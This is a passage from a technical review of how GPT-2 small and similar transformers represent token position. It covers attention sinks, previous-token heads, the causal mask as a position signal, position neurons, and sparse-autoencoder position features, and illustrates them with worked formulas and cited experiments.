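| Set the key weights for the three large coordinates to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

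A head that attended evenly to all available tokens would score about 0.034 on this measure. Swapping the effective encodings therefore removes the sink from position 0 completely. According to Ran-Milo and colleagues, the sink moves to the position that receives the transplanted encoding, and swapping position 0 with positions other than 1 has a similar effect. Swapping the directions of the original position vectors at the same point changes almost nothing, so later layers must respond mainly to what the first MLP computes from the first position vector.

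The evidence for the query bias is less complete. When the bias is removed, position 0 still receives about seven times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components contribute but do not identify them. One candidate is a component that most queries share, which would act like a second bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that models without query biases could produce sinks this way.

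Skipping every MLP changes the whole model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first MLP's treatment of position 0. The random-coordinate control is also easy to pass, because most coordinates of the effective encoding at position 0 are near zero. With all position vectors removed, the first token still receives about three times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, perhaps because the causal mask still distinguishes it by letting it attend only to itself.

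The short texts are another limitation. For the first token to get 56% of the attention among 30 tokens, its exponentiated score must be about 37 times that of a typical other token. With the same factor, it would get only about 4% among 1,000 tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues report qualitatively similar results at other lengths, but the sink's strength at 40 tokens may not hold over the full window.

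### Neurons that switch a head off

The query bias is the same at every token, so it can't by itself switch a head off at some tokens and on at others. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that help do this. An active neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and a later head's query matrix can turn that vector into a query that matches the first token's key.

For a neuron that writes along the unit vector $w$, they scored this effect as

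$$h = (wW_Q)\cdot k_0,$$

where $k_0$ is the head's key at the first token. A positive score predicts that the neuron increases attention to the first token and weakens the head's output. A negative score predicts the opposite.

They then tested neuron 3594, which had the highest score for L5H0 in layer 4. They removed its contribution from that head's input at the current token and left the rest of the model's computation alone. Where the neuron had been active, the head attended less to the first token and its output had a larger norm, which shows that the neuron normally suppresses the head. They also reported five other neurons, in layers 14 to 20, that increase or decrease a head's attention to the first token.

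All these neurons are in Stanford's retrained GPT-2 medium. Its L5H0 is a different head from L5H0 in GPT-2 small, which is an induction head. Gurnee and colleagues do not report the same test on GPT-2 small, but that model has the same kinds of components, so it could plausibly have similar neurons.

### How attention to the first token can encode position

A head that attends equally to $n$ tokens gives the first one a weight of $1/n$. As the text gets longer, the weight falls by

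$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

with each new token. From $n=10$ to $n=11$, it falls by 0.009. From 500 to 501, it falls by only 0.000004. The signal is therefore sharp near the start of a text and very faint later on.

The head constructed in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, described earlier, outputs exactly this weight. The paper also proves that the next MLP can convert $1/n$ to $n$, and that later heads can use the result to compute relative distance. The proof sets the model's parameters by hand, so it shows that a model could use this method, not that GPT-2 small does. The construction also needs a token that always marks the start. In GPT-2 small, the unusual vector at position 0 could serve as the marker, whichever token is there.

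A sink changes the strength of the signal. If the first token's exponentiated score is $A$ times that of every other token, its weight is

$$\frac{A}{A+n-1}.$$

With $A=37$, as in the estimate above, the weight falls by about 0.00013 from $n=500$ to $n=501$. This drop is about 32 times the one under equal attention, but it is still too small to identify an exact position in real text, because differences between words also change the weight. The weight could still indicate a rough position, since it is 27% at $n=100$ and 7% at $n=500$.

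This calculation assumes that the first token's advantage is the same at every position. In GPT-2 small, the current token's position vector is part of the query and can change that advantage, so attention to the first token can vary with position because of the mask, the position table or both.

### Finding the right word for an acronym

The mask may provide position information when GPT-2 small completes a three-letter acronym. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, used 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should complete with "WVZ". They chose rare combinations, so the model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. In every prompt, the initial capital of each word is a separate token.

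They located the relevant heads by replacing activations with those from altered prompts, for example ones with a different third word. The model kept its performance when they replaced the outputs of all but eight heads with averages over the dataset. But all the prompts have the same layout, so the averages could still carry position information, and the result does not show that the eight heads can do the task without position signals from the other heads.

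Four of the eight heads, L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4, copy the required letter from the full name to the acronym. Their weights support this role because together they map a capital letter with a space before it to the same letter without the space. L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 mostly attend to the previous token and carry information about the preceding word forward. L5H8 then helps move this information to the acronym.

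For the second and third letters, the model can use the acronym so far to work out which word comes next. The first letter has no earlier letter to go by, so García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for a position signal. They swapped the position vectors of two initial capitals, and the attention of the four letter-copying heads, the only heads they tested, hardly changed for every pair they tried.

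They then tried an idea from *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), which had found a head that derives position from the causal mask in a smaller model. If attention to the first token decreases with position, a later head could use the difference to tell the initial capitals apart. With a start token at position 0 and "The" at position 1, the capitals are at positions 2, 4 and 6. Attention spread equally over all visible tokens would give the first token very different weights from these positions, namely 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7.

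To test this, García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the amounts of attention from two capital letters to the first token, one head at a time. They then made the swap simultaneously in every head where it had reduced performance by at least 1%. Swapping the amounts for the first and third words shifted L8H11's attention between those words, especially when the model was predicting the first letter. When they also swapped the position vectors, the model's average prediction changed from the first word's initial to the third's. Swaps between neighbouring words had little effect.

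This intervention shows that L8H11 is influenced by how much attention earlier heads give to the first token, but it does not directly show that the mask causes the difference between the capitals. The failed position-vector swap makes the mask the more likely source, because the swap would also have exchanged any difference caused by the capitals' own position vectors. However, the first capital follows "The" and the third follows a word fragment, which could also affect how much they attend to the first token.

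The effect also occurs within the first seven positions, where the signal from the mask is strongest. The experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore provides evidence that GPT-2 small uses the signal over short distances, but little evidence about whether it does so later in the window.

### Early heads that write absolute position

Adler and colleagues found a longer-range signal in the five heads that write the second position code described earlier. Their method starts from a *mean field*, a prediction of a head's output that ignores word order. If the current token is $s$, the prediction is

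$$\hat z = \sum_t \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}\,\mu_t.$$

The sums run over the different tokens in the text. $W_{st}$ is the average attention from $s$ to token $t$ when $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$ is the average value vector for $t$. Adler and colleagues estimated these averages from about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText, then compared the direction of each head's average output with the prediction. All five position-writing heads were among the seven heads whose directions differed most from the prediction.

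A large departure alone does not show that a head writes position, because induction heads also rank high. Adler and colleagues therefore subtracted the average output for each token from the heads' outputs, then fitted a linear formula to predict the current token's position from what remained. It explained about 67% of the variance in position, compared with almost none when they shuffled the positions. If the positions were spread evenly from 8 to 191, the typical error would be about 30 positions.

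Decoding position from a head shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Position could also be decoded from L2H1, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, so decoding alone does not distinguish these five heads. They differ from heads like L2H1 in how much of their output varies with position.

L1H2 mostly attends to the previous token, and L1H10 attends widely across the text. Both can pick up position from the tokens they attend to. At 90% or more of positions, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 attend more to the first token than to any other. The first token's value is always the same, so it carries no information about the current token's position. Adler and colleagues describe these heads in their main text as moving the first token's position, but conclude in their more detailed appendix that the heads encode the current token's position through how much they attend to the first token.

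In the formula for a head's output, changing $a_i$ moves the output along a line between $v_0$ and $\bar v_i$, so a later head can read $a_i$ from the output. On its own, $a_i$ explains 36% of the variation in L1H3's output, 23% in L1H8's and 41% in L2H7's. Some of the remaining position information comes from changes in how the heads distribute attention among nearby tokens.

In L1H3 and L1H8, attention to the first token falls as the text continues. In L2H7, attention rises, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between attention and position. The mask alone would make attention fall, so L2H7 must use some other position information. Adler and colleagues attribute the changes in all three heads to the current token's position vector. A linear function of the position table explains 99.6% of the variation in $a_i$ for L1H3, 93.5% for L1H8 and 91.1% for L2H7.

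These close fits do not show where the signal comes from. Each row of the table has 768 numbers, and the analysis covers fewer than 200 positions, so a linear function of the table could reproduce almost any dependence on position, including $1/n$. For L1H3 and L1H8, the mask could still cause part of the decline. Changing only the current token's position vector and measuring $a_i$ again would test this more directly.

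The interventions give some evidence that later heads use the position code. Removing it from all five heads raised the model's loss and changed attention most in layer 2. The loss rose by 0.016 for tokens that begin a word and by 0.002 for punctuation, but fell by 0.006 for tokens that continue a word. This experiment also removed position information from L1H2 and L1H10, so it does not show how much the model relies on the three heads that attend mostly to the first token.

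## How heads find the previous token: tests by intervention

Many tasks, such as assembling a word from its pieces or copying a phrase, require a model to know which token comes just before each one. In GPT-2 small, *previous-token heads* provide this information by attending mainly to the token one place back. Interventions suggest that the main ones don't depend on the exact position-embedding table, as they would if they read the current position from it and attended to the position before. Early layers can use the causal mask to help rebuild the order of nearby tokens. Heads in layers 1 to 3 then seem to favour later tokens but give the current one a low score, so the previous token gets the most attention.

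### Which heads look back one token

In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, average attention is higher at a distance of one token than at any other distance. This is a loose criterion, so it helps to divide the average at the second-strongest distance by the average at the strongest. A low ratio means that the previous token stands out clearly. Eleven heads lead the ranking:

| Head | Second-strongest ÷ strongest |
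|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.01 |
| L5H6 | 0.18 |
| L2H2, L3H3 | 0.33 |
| L1H0, L2H4, L6H8, L7H0 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| L3H2, L3H7, L8H7 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

If attention falls by the same factor with each further step back, a ratio of 0.33 means the previous token gets two-thirds of the attention, and a ratio of 0.01 means it gets 99%. However, the ratio largely leaves out attention to the first token, the attention sink, because that token is at a different distance from every current token, so attention to it hardly raises the average at any one distance. Some heads in the table, especially the later ones, could therefore give most of their attention to the first token.

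Other studies agree about L4H11 but less about the other heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists ten previous-token heads, which include six of the eleven but not L3H3. L1H2, which Adler and colleagues found to attend mostly to the previous token, is on neither list. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* identifies L4H11 as a previous-token head based on all of its features. On acronym prompts, though, García-Carrasco and colleagues grouped L4H11 with L1H0 and L2H2 as "fuzzy" previous-token heads.

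### Blurring the position table

To test whether these heads depend on the exact table, one can replace each row with the average of a group of consecutive rows. With groups of ten, positions 20 to 29 all get the same vector. For nine tokens out of ten, the table then no longer distinguishes the current position from the previous one.

GPT-2 small's output hardly changes with groups of 5, 10 or 20, and starts to break down only at around 50 or 100. In one test prompt, the model has to repeat a string exactly after more than ten examples. It gives a probability of over 99% to "apple" as the first word of its answer when the string is "apple orange", and to "orange" when the string is "orange apple". Both results hold after the blurring, even though the model needs to know the order of the two words to choose correctly. The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 on a passage of ordinary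 web text also stay nearly the same.

Averaging the position embeddings in groups of ten removes the differences between neighbours in each group but keeps approximate position, since no vector moves more than about 3° around the helix. In groups of 100, some vectors move by about 35°, which may be why performance breaks down. If the averaging includes position 0, large groups also dilute its unusual vector, which could weaken the attention sink.

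The clearest exceptions are L0H4 and L0H7, whose attention depends on the exact position embedding table. Both have sharply local kernels, and *positional kernels of attention heads* uses L0H7 as its example of a local pattern. Because both heads are in layer 0, no earlier layer could restore the lost detail for them. The main previous-token heads keep working when L0H4 and L0H7 are disturbed, so they probably don't rely much on these two.

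The evidence for these effects is mostly plots of short stretches of text and a few prompts. The plots clearly show that L4H11's pattern survives, but not how much harm the blurring does on average over many texts.

### Rebuilding order with the causal mask

A blurred table can still provide exact order once a head has averaged over it. Suppose the position vectors are identical within groups of three, and a head reads the value 1 from the first three tokens and 4 from the next three. If it attends evenly to all available tokens, its outputs at the six positions are

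$$1,\quad 1,\quad 1,\quad 1.75,\quad 2.2,\quad 2.5.$$

The last three tokens have the same position vector but different outputs, because the causal mask lets each one attend to one more token than the one before it. Layer 0 has two heads with nearly uniform kernels, L0H5 and L0H11, that could have a similar effect.

Order can also come from the words themselves, without any position table. Suppose the values are unit vectors at right angles, and a head again attends evenly. The averages of the first $m$ and the first $n$ values, where $m<n$, have $m$ values in common. Their dot product is $1/n$ and their lengths are $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their cosine is

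$$\frac{1/n}{(1/\sqrt{m})(1/\sqrt{n})} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

The tenth output has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the eleventh and 0.71 with the twentieth, so nearby tokens have similar vectors, whatever the words are.

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) found this pattern in small models without position embeddings. They trained six-layer models on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string of digits. For each token, they took pairs of positions up to and including its own and counted how often the nearer position's vector was more similar to the token's. In the token embeddings, it was more similar in about half of the pairs, as expected by chance. After one layer, the share was 97% to 99% in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones. In the trained models, it fell to between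 76% and 85% by the last layer. Models without a causal mask did not show the pattern.

An earlier theory was that position is stored in the variance of each vector's entries, which shrinks as a head averages over more tokens. Zuo and colleagues found that variance was a less reliable guide in trained models, with as few as 43% of pairs in the expected order in the last layer. They also trained probes to predict position, and in almost every layer the best predictor was a vector's cosine with the vector at the last position.

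These experiments used inputs of at most 32 tokens, and they show that order is available but not that the models use similarity to recover it. Uniform attention would also give a weak signal late in a long text, where the 500th output would have a cosine of 0.999 with the 501st and 0.998 with the 502nd. A head with a slowly decaying kernel would do better. If its attention is multiplied by $\rho$ with each step back, outputs $d$ places apart have a cosine of about $\rho^d$ anywhere in the window. With $\rho = 0.98$, that is 0.98 for neighbours and 0.82 for tokens ten places apart. Seven of the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's layer 0 have slowly decaying kernels, so the model has heads suited to this method.

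In GPT-2 small, this information has to pass through attention, where an experimenter can interrupt it. The test sets attention to the previous token to zero at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3 and leaves the position table intact. This clearly disrupts L4H11's attention pattern, whereas blurring the table did not.

L4H11 must therefore use information that earlier heads move from the previous token. But blocking attention removes the previous token's identity along with any information about order. L4H11 might use the identity of the previous word, such as "ninja", to find that word one place back. The test does not show whether L4H11 relies on identity or order.

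### Why favouring later tokens works

A reader suggested in a comment on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* that the helix might let a head look back a chosen number of tokens. A query that points at the target position gives a very broad peak, as the earlier calculation showed, but one that points along the curve separates neighbouring tokens much better.

To compare the two, round one turn of the helix to 500 positions, so that the angle per step is $\omega = 2\pi/500 \approx 0.0126$. Use only the circular part of the helix, with radius $r$. If the query points at the target position, the target's two neighbours score less than the target by only

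$$r^2(1-\cos\omega) \approx 0.00008\,r^2.$$

Now let the query point along the tangent at position $i$, the direction in which the curve is moving. For the circle, this is $r(-\sin\omega i, \cos\omega i)$, and the score becomes

$$r^2(-\sin\omega i\cos\omega j + \cos\omega i\sin\omega j) = r^2\sin\omega(j-i).$$

The score is zero at the current token, positive just after it and negative just before it. One step changes the score by about $0.0126\,r^2$, roughly 160 times as much as before. The tangent at $i$ is the position vector rotated by 90 degrees, so the same query and key matrices work at every position. Any smooth curve gives the same advantage, because a score changes much less near its peak than on a slope.

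The larger difference matters because the residual stream at layer 2 also contains information about words and other things, and some of it lies along the position directions. A word that shifts a score by $0.001\,r^2$ can easily move the peak to another token in the first method, but it would not change the order of neighbouring tokens in the second.

L2H2's scores before the mask fit the second method. Among nearby tokens, later ones score higher, including those after the current token. The mask then removes the future tokens. L3H3 and several other early heads have a similar pattern.

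The plots do not prove that the slope comes from the tangent, because the query bias can also raise the scores of later positions, as it does in layer 0. The circle alone would also need very large scores. For attention to fall to a third with each step back, the score must drop by about 1.1 per step. With the tangent, this requires $r^2$ to be about 87 after the head's matrices and scaling, compared with about 14,000 for pointing at the target. The strongest term in L0H1's scores covers a range of only about 22 after scaling. L2H2 therefore probably gets some of its slope from the query bias or from position directions outside the main circle.

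On a circle, the tangent also gives high scores to tokens 250 to 500 places back, where the sine is positive again. Adding a steady rise of about $0.003\,r^2$ per position would keep all of those scores below the previous token's. The helix's axis or the query bias could produce this rise.

A head can also produce a real peak from a learned table. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a two-layer model with no MLPs, in which a layer 0 head attends to the previous token. When the input is only the position vectors and the current position is 8, the score is highest at position 7. Positions 6 and 8 have the next highest scores, about equal to each other, and position 7 gets nearly all the attention. When random words are added, position 7 and the start token get most of the attention, and positions 6 and 8 get about 7% each. Another head in that layer gives 59% of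 its attention to the token two places back when its input is only the position vectors.

That model's table is also a helix, so the shape alone does not determine which method a head uses. These two heads probably rely on the table's weaker directions.

### Removing the current token

A score that only rose with position would favor the current token over the previous one, because the mask hides later tokens. The early previous-token heads avoid this by giving a low score to tokens that match the current token. The current token always matches itself, so it no longer gets the highest score.

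In this invented example, the position score falls by 1 with each step back, and a token's score falls by 4 if it matches the current token.

| | Three back | Two back | Previous | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Attention without the penalty | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| Attention with the penalty | 9% | 24% | 64% | 3% |
| With the penalty, if the previous token is a copy of the current one | 24% | 64% | 3% | 9% |

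In the last row, token identity interferes with position. In a phrase such as "very very good", the second "very" matches the first, so the head lowers the score of both and attends too far back. GPT-2 small's previous-token heads, even L4H11, do have trouble with immediate repetitions.

This also complicates the use of extended position embeddings, which come from a text that repeats one word. All its tokens match, so the penalty lowers all scores equally and the softmax cancels it. The early heads should then attend mostly to the current token, so beyond layer 2 the extended embeddings probably leave out some of what these heads write in normal text.

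### L4H11 combines the earlier heads

L4H11's scores peak at the previous token, while the scores in six earlier heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) dip at the current token. A head can lower the current token's score just by comparing tokens for a match, but it needs information about which token is the previous one to raise that token's score in particular. The six early heads could provide this information, and L4H11 would then combine their imprecise signals into a sharper one.

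One way to test this is to average the extended position embeddings in groups of ten just before a chosen head. Doing this before L2H2 severely damages its attention pattern, but doing it before L4H11 has little effect. By layer 4, the early heads have already written their results into the residual stream, and the averaging leaves most of those results in place.

This also explains why L2H2 still works when the original table is blurred. Layers 0 and 1 can still rebuild the fine differences before L2H2 uses them, but not when the averaging happens just before L2H2.

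The comparison is evidence that L4H11 depends on earlier heads, but not that it depends on those six in particular, because the test did not remove their outputs one by one. The studies that independently identify L4H11 as a previous-token head did not repeat these interventions, so they support its role but not this explanation of how it finds the token.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, provides some related evidence from the weights. For a component that writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and another that reads from it through a matrix $R$, Wang computed

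$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is large when the second component reads mainly from the directions in which the first one writes. If the two were randomly oriented, $C^2$ would average 1/768.

Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position table more than chance would predict, while almost all other heads read it less. This fits the idea that heads in layers 1 and 2 read position from the residual stream and L4H11 mainly uses their results. But layer 0 also reads the table less than chance would predict, even though L0H4 and L0H7 depend on it. These findings can be compatible because the result for layer 0 combines all of its heads and includes what they read as values, which need not contain position. $C$ also ignores the overall size of the matrices, so a head can read mostly token information and still have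 a position term large enough to direct its attention.

### Changing what L4H11 attends to

One use of L4H11 is to help induction heads copy text. If "turtle" follows "ninja", L4H11 attends from "turtle" to "ninja" and writes information about "ninja" at "turtle". When "ninja" appears again, an induction head can use that information to attend to "turtle" and predict it.

One test is to edit L4H11's attention when the model is prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate". After the model has repeated "ninja", it normally gives "turtle" a 99% probability. The edit makes L4H11 attend to "ninja" from "pirate" instead of from "turtle", and doubles the head's output. The model then gives "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%.

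Without the doubling, the edit has little effect. Later layers may also use the early previous-token heads, which still mark "turtle" as the word after "ninja". The test, run on a single prompt, therefore shows that L4H11's output can redirect copying when it is strong enough, but not that the model normally depends on this head.

The weights suggest that the connection is not limited to that prompt. Wang identified five induction heads by their behaviour, and for each one, L4H11 was the earlier head whose output aligned best with what the induction head's keys read. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also reports strong links from L4H11 and L5H6 to the keys of induction heads, using a measure that ignores how much the weights amplify each direction. Both methods show only that information can pass between the heads, not how much does on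 a given text.

Wang also tested how much copying depends on particular directions in the residual stream. The model received 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so any fall in loss on the second block measures copying. Wang then removed two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the final prediction:

| Directions removed | Reduction in copying | Increase in loss on ordinary text |
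|---|---|---|
| Top two PCA directions of the position table | 31.3% | 0.4 |
| Two shared directions most specific to position | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| Two random directions | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Wang chose the second pair from the ten directions that the heads and the embedding tables use most, taking the two that line up most with the position table relative to the token table. Copying therefore depends heavily on directions related to position, but the position table's most prominent directions are not the ones that matter most for copying. Removing the second pair also makes the model considerably worse on ordinary text, so its effect is not specific to copying.

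### Previous-token attention without a position table

In a rotary model, the score depends directly on the distance between two tokens, so a head does not need the tangent method or a reconstructed order. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) studied how a four-layer rotary language model with 67 million parameters attends to recent tokens. It split the model's weights into simple components, many of which span several heads.

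In layer 1, one query component and one key component were active on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). In several heads, their combined effect on the attention score was strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component made no visible difference.

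The heads do not seem to be duplicates, because they read mostly different information from the recent tokens. Together they could carry forward more about the previous token than one head could, although the measured differences between them were small. GPT-2 small's early previous-token heads might share a mechanism in the same way. Intervening on one head at a time would not reveal this, because a mechanism spread across several heads would look like several separate mechanisms.

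## Neurons and dictionary features that respond to position

Some neurons in the early layers of GPT-2-style models are active only at certain positions, almost regardless of the text. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into simpler features, also find some that respond to particular ranges of positions. Researchers found nearly all of these neurons and features by recording when they are active, and have rarely tested how the model behaves without them.

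### Measuring a neuron's dependence on position

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with learned position embeddings. While looking for neurons that never activate, they noticed some that activate only at the first few positions, so they searched for other neurons that depend on position. OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero, so each neuron is clearly on or off.

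For each neuron, they recorded how often it was on at each position in full-length texts from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. Let $\phi_t$ be this frequency at position $t$, and $\phi$ its average over all $T$ positions. The *mutual information* between position and the neuron's state is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left[\phi_t \log\frac{\phi_t}{\phi} + (1-\phi_t)\log\frac{1-\phi_t}{1-\phi}\right].$$

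This measures how much knowing the position helps predict whether the neuron is on. If the frequency is the same at every position, every logarithm is zero and so is the score. Suppose instead that a neuron is always on in the first half of the window and always off in the second, so that $\phi = 1/2$. At each position in the first half, the first term is $\log 2$ and the second is zero, and in the second half the values are swapped. The average is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest score an on/off neuron can get.

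Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05, which is a fairly low bar. A neuron that is on two-thirds of the time in the first half of the window and one-third of the time in the second scores 0.057, even though the text must account for most of its behaviour. However, the score is an average over the whole window, so neurons that respond to only a few positions score low. In OPT's window of 2,048 tokens, a neuron that is always on at the first 17 positions and off everywhere else scores 0.048. The search could therefore miss some of the neurons that prompted the search.

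### Oscillating neurons in OPT

The most striking position neurons in OPT oscillate, staying on throughout some ranges of positions and off between them, regardless of the text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strongly oscillating neurons with similar patterns, each shifted relative to the others. Together they cover every position without redundancy.

Ten on/off signals can give only an approximate position. If each neuron switched four times over the window, their combined state would change at most 40 times, dividing the window into blocks of about 50 tokens. Later layers also receive the strength of each neuron's output, which could locate the token more precisely.

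A neuron can easily produce this pattern from a table that contains waves. Its input is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so the circular part of a helix gives it a sine wave, and ReLU sets the lower part of the wave to zero. But Luo and Love did not find strong oscillations in the average similarities of this model's table. The neurons may use waves that cancel out in the average, or position signals that earlier components wrote.

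Oscillating neurons are the most common type of position neuron in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, while the larger models have none. Voita and colleagues suspect that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. Larger models could also spread position over combinations of neurons, which a search of individual neurons would miss.

To see how these neurons develop, researchers trained new 125-million-parameter models on OpenWebText. The model with position embeddings had strong position neurons after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 training batches, but had oscillating ones only at 300,000. A model trained for 300,000 batches without position embeddings also had position neurons, but none of them oscillated.

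The causal mask could explain this difference because it can provide a signal that falls steadily with position, such as the $1/n$ weight described earlier. A neuron that depends only on this signal can switch just once, so it can separate early positions from late ones but can't alternate. However, oscillating neurons appeared late in training even with a position table, so the model without one might have developed them with more training.

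### Similar neurons in retrained GPT-2 models

Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure on Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models and found neurons with various position patterns, mostly in layers 0 to 2. Most examples in their main text come from GPT-2 medium, but they also plotted 20 from retrained GPT-2 small. GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU, so its neurons do not switch off as cleanly as OPT's.

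"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" searches for *universal* neurons, whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in other copies of the model trained on the same data from different random weights. About 4.2% of the neurons in retrained GPT-2 small passed the test, compared with 1.2% in GPT-2 medium. Some of these are position neurons, which can match only if they are active at roughly the same positions, so some position patterns are reproducible across training runs. The inputs were 512 tokens long, so this evidence covers only the first half of the window.

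Gurnee and colleagues point out that it is unclear why the model needs these neurons. A neuron that depends only on position adds the same vector at position $t$ in every text. Training could instead have added that vector to row $t$ of the position table, with the same result and less variation between texts.

One possible reason is that a neuron in layer 0 adds its output only after that layer's attention has finished. Everything in the position table affects that attention, and a longer position vector reduces the token embedding's share of the LayerNorm output. Another possible reason is that a neuron can turn the table's smooth curve into a sharp boundary. The neurons also may not be purely positional, and their variation between texts may carry information about the words. The activity patterns alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

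### A neuron that measures distance

For OpenAI's own GPT-2 small, the most detailed analysis concerns neuron 1168 in layer 0. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* shows how this neuron can use the position table to detect words that last appeared a long way back. The neuron gets position information through L0H5, the duplicate-token head that attends about equally to every copy of the current token, including the current one. All the copies have the same token embedding, so the head's output contains information about that token and about the average of the copies' position vectors.

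Let $g(t)$ be the input that a position vector at $t$ gives the neuron through L0H5. It falls in a nearly straight line and crosses zero at about position 500. If a token at position 500 has no earlier copy, the neuron receives $g(500)$. If there is a copy at position 200, it receives

$$\frac{g(200)+g(500)}{2},$$

which is higher. This is not enough to identify a repeated token, because a new token at position 100 would give a higher value still. But the other parts of layer 0 also send the neuron position information, and their contribution roughly cancels the slope of $g$. After the first 200 positions, the total for tokens without an earlier copy is nearly constant.

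For a token with copies at positions $i_1, \ldots, i_n$, the last of which is the current one, the neuron receives an additional

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(i_j)-g(i_n)\big).$$

Because $g$ is nearly a straight line, this is proportional to the copies' average distance from the current token. An average distance of 100 tokens adds about 1.0. The current token counts as distance 0, so a single earlier copy must be 200 tokens back to add the same amount. In real text, the neuron tends to respond to key terms that appear about once a paragraph, but not to common words, whose copies are too close together.

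The calculation treats the LayerNorm before the MLP as a fixed scale and leaves out the token embedding's effect on the neuron. It also covers only the neuron's input, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron's output. Still, it illustrates how a mutual-information search for neurons that track absolute position could easily miss neuron 1168, which uses the position table mainly to measure distance.

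GPT-2 may have a second way to measure the distance between copies. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* presents a simplified version and compares it to twisted-pair cable, in which two wires pick up the same interference and the receiver removes it by subtracting one signal from the other. In GPT-2, pairs of nearly identical oscillating neurons would correspond to the pairs of wires.

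### Position features at the input

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to describe activations in cleaner units. From an activation $x$, it computes a long list of feature strengths $f$, then uses them to reconstruct $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

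Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features. Each feature adds its own direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. The standard SAEs for GPT-2 small are by Joseph Bloom, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Each of the 12 layers has one SAE for the residual stream, with 24,576 features.

The SAE for the input to layer 0 is especially easy to check, because every possible input is the sum of one token embedding and one position embedding. To find its position features, one can average each feature's strength over all tokens at each position and take the feature's highest average. This measure identifies the 50 or so features mentioned earlier, which cover the first 128 positions. Their strength hardly depends on the token, and almost all the other features are unaffected by position. The SAE has separated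 the two parts of the sum almost completely, although its training did not specify that there were two parts.

Most position features cover a range of neighbouring positions. The first few positions each have at least one feature of their own, which fits the wide spacing of the earliest vectors in the table. The ranges result from the ReLU. Before it, a feature's strength follows something close to a sine wave, and only one peak within the 128 positions rises above zero. On an idealised circle with radius $r$ and a turn of 512 positions, a feature centred on position $s$ would have the strength

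$$f(t) = \max\!\left(0,\; r\cos\frac{2\pi(t-s)}{512} - b\right),$$

where a higher threshold $b$ gives a narrower range. Each feature then covers one short section of the curve.

### Failure on longer inputs

This SAE was useful only up to position 127, because its training texts were at most 128 tokens long. On longer inputs, its reconstructions become worse than a random vector of similar norm. Features for early positions activate again at much later ones. Token features also respond to the wrong tokens. For example, one for arrows such as "->" also responds to the word fragment "leep".

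The SAE's training never included rows 128 to 1023, seven-eighths of the position table. It has no features for these rows, so it wrongly represents them as a mixture of the features it does have. A little extra training on longer texts might fix this. GPT-2 small does not have this problem because its training covered the full window.

Other SAEs for GPT-2 small have the same limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes eight SAEs for layer 8, with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens. A larger dictionary does not compensate for positions missing from the training data.

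*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) reports that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the average feature strength goes through two waves over the 1,024 positions, like the two turns of the helix, while in layers 1 to 3 it goes through four. Setting the position embeddings to zero or shuffling them removes the waves. The post tentatively suggests that the early layers contain a separate set of position features, and that the model doubles the frequency of the original wave there.

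The doubling could also come from the SAE. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE may use one feature for the upper half of a wave and another for the lower half. Their sum is

$$\max(0,\sin x) + \max(0,-\sin x) = |\sin x|,$$

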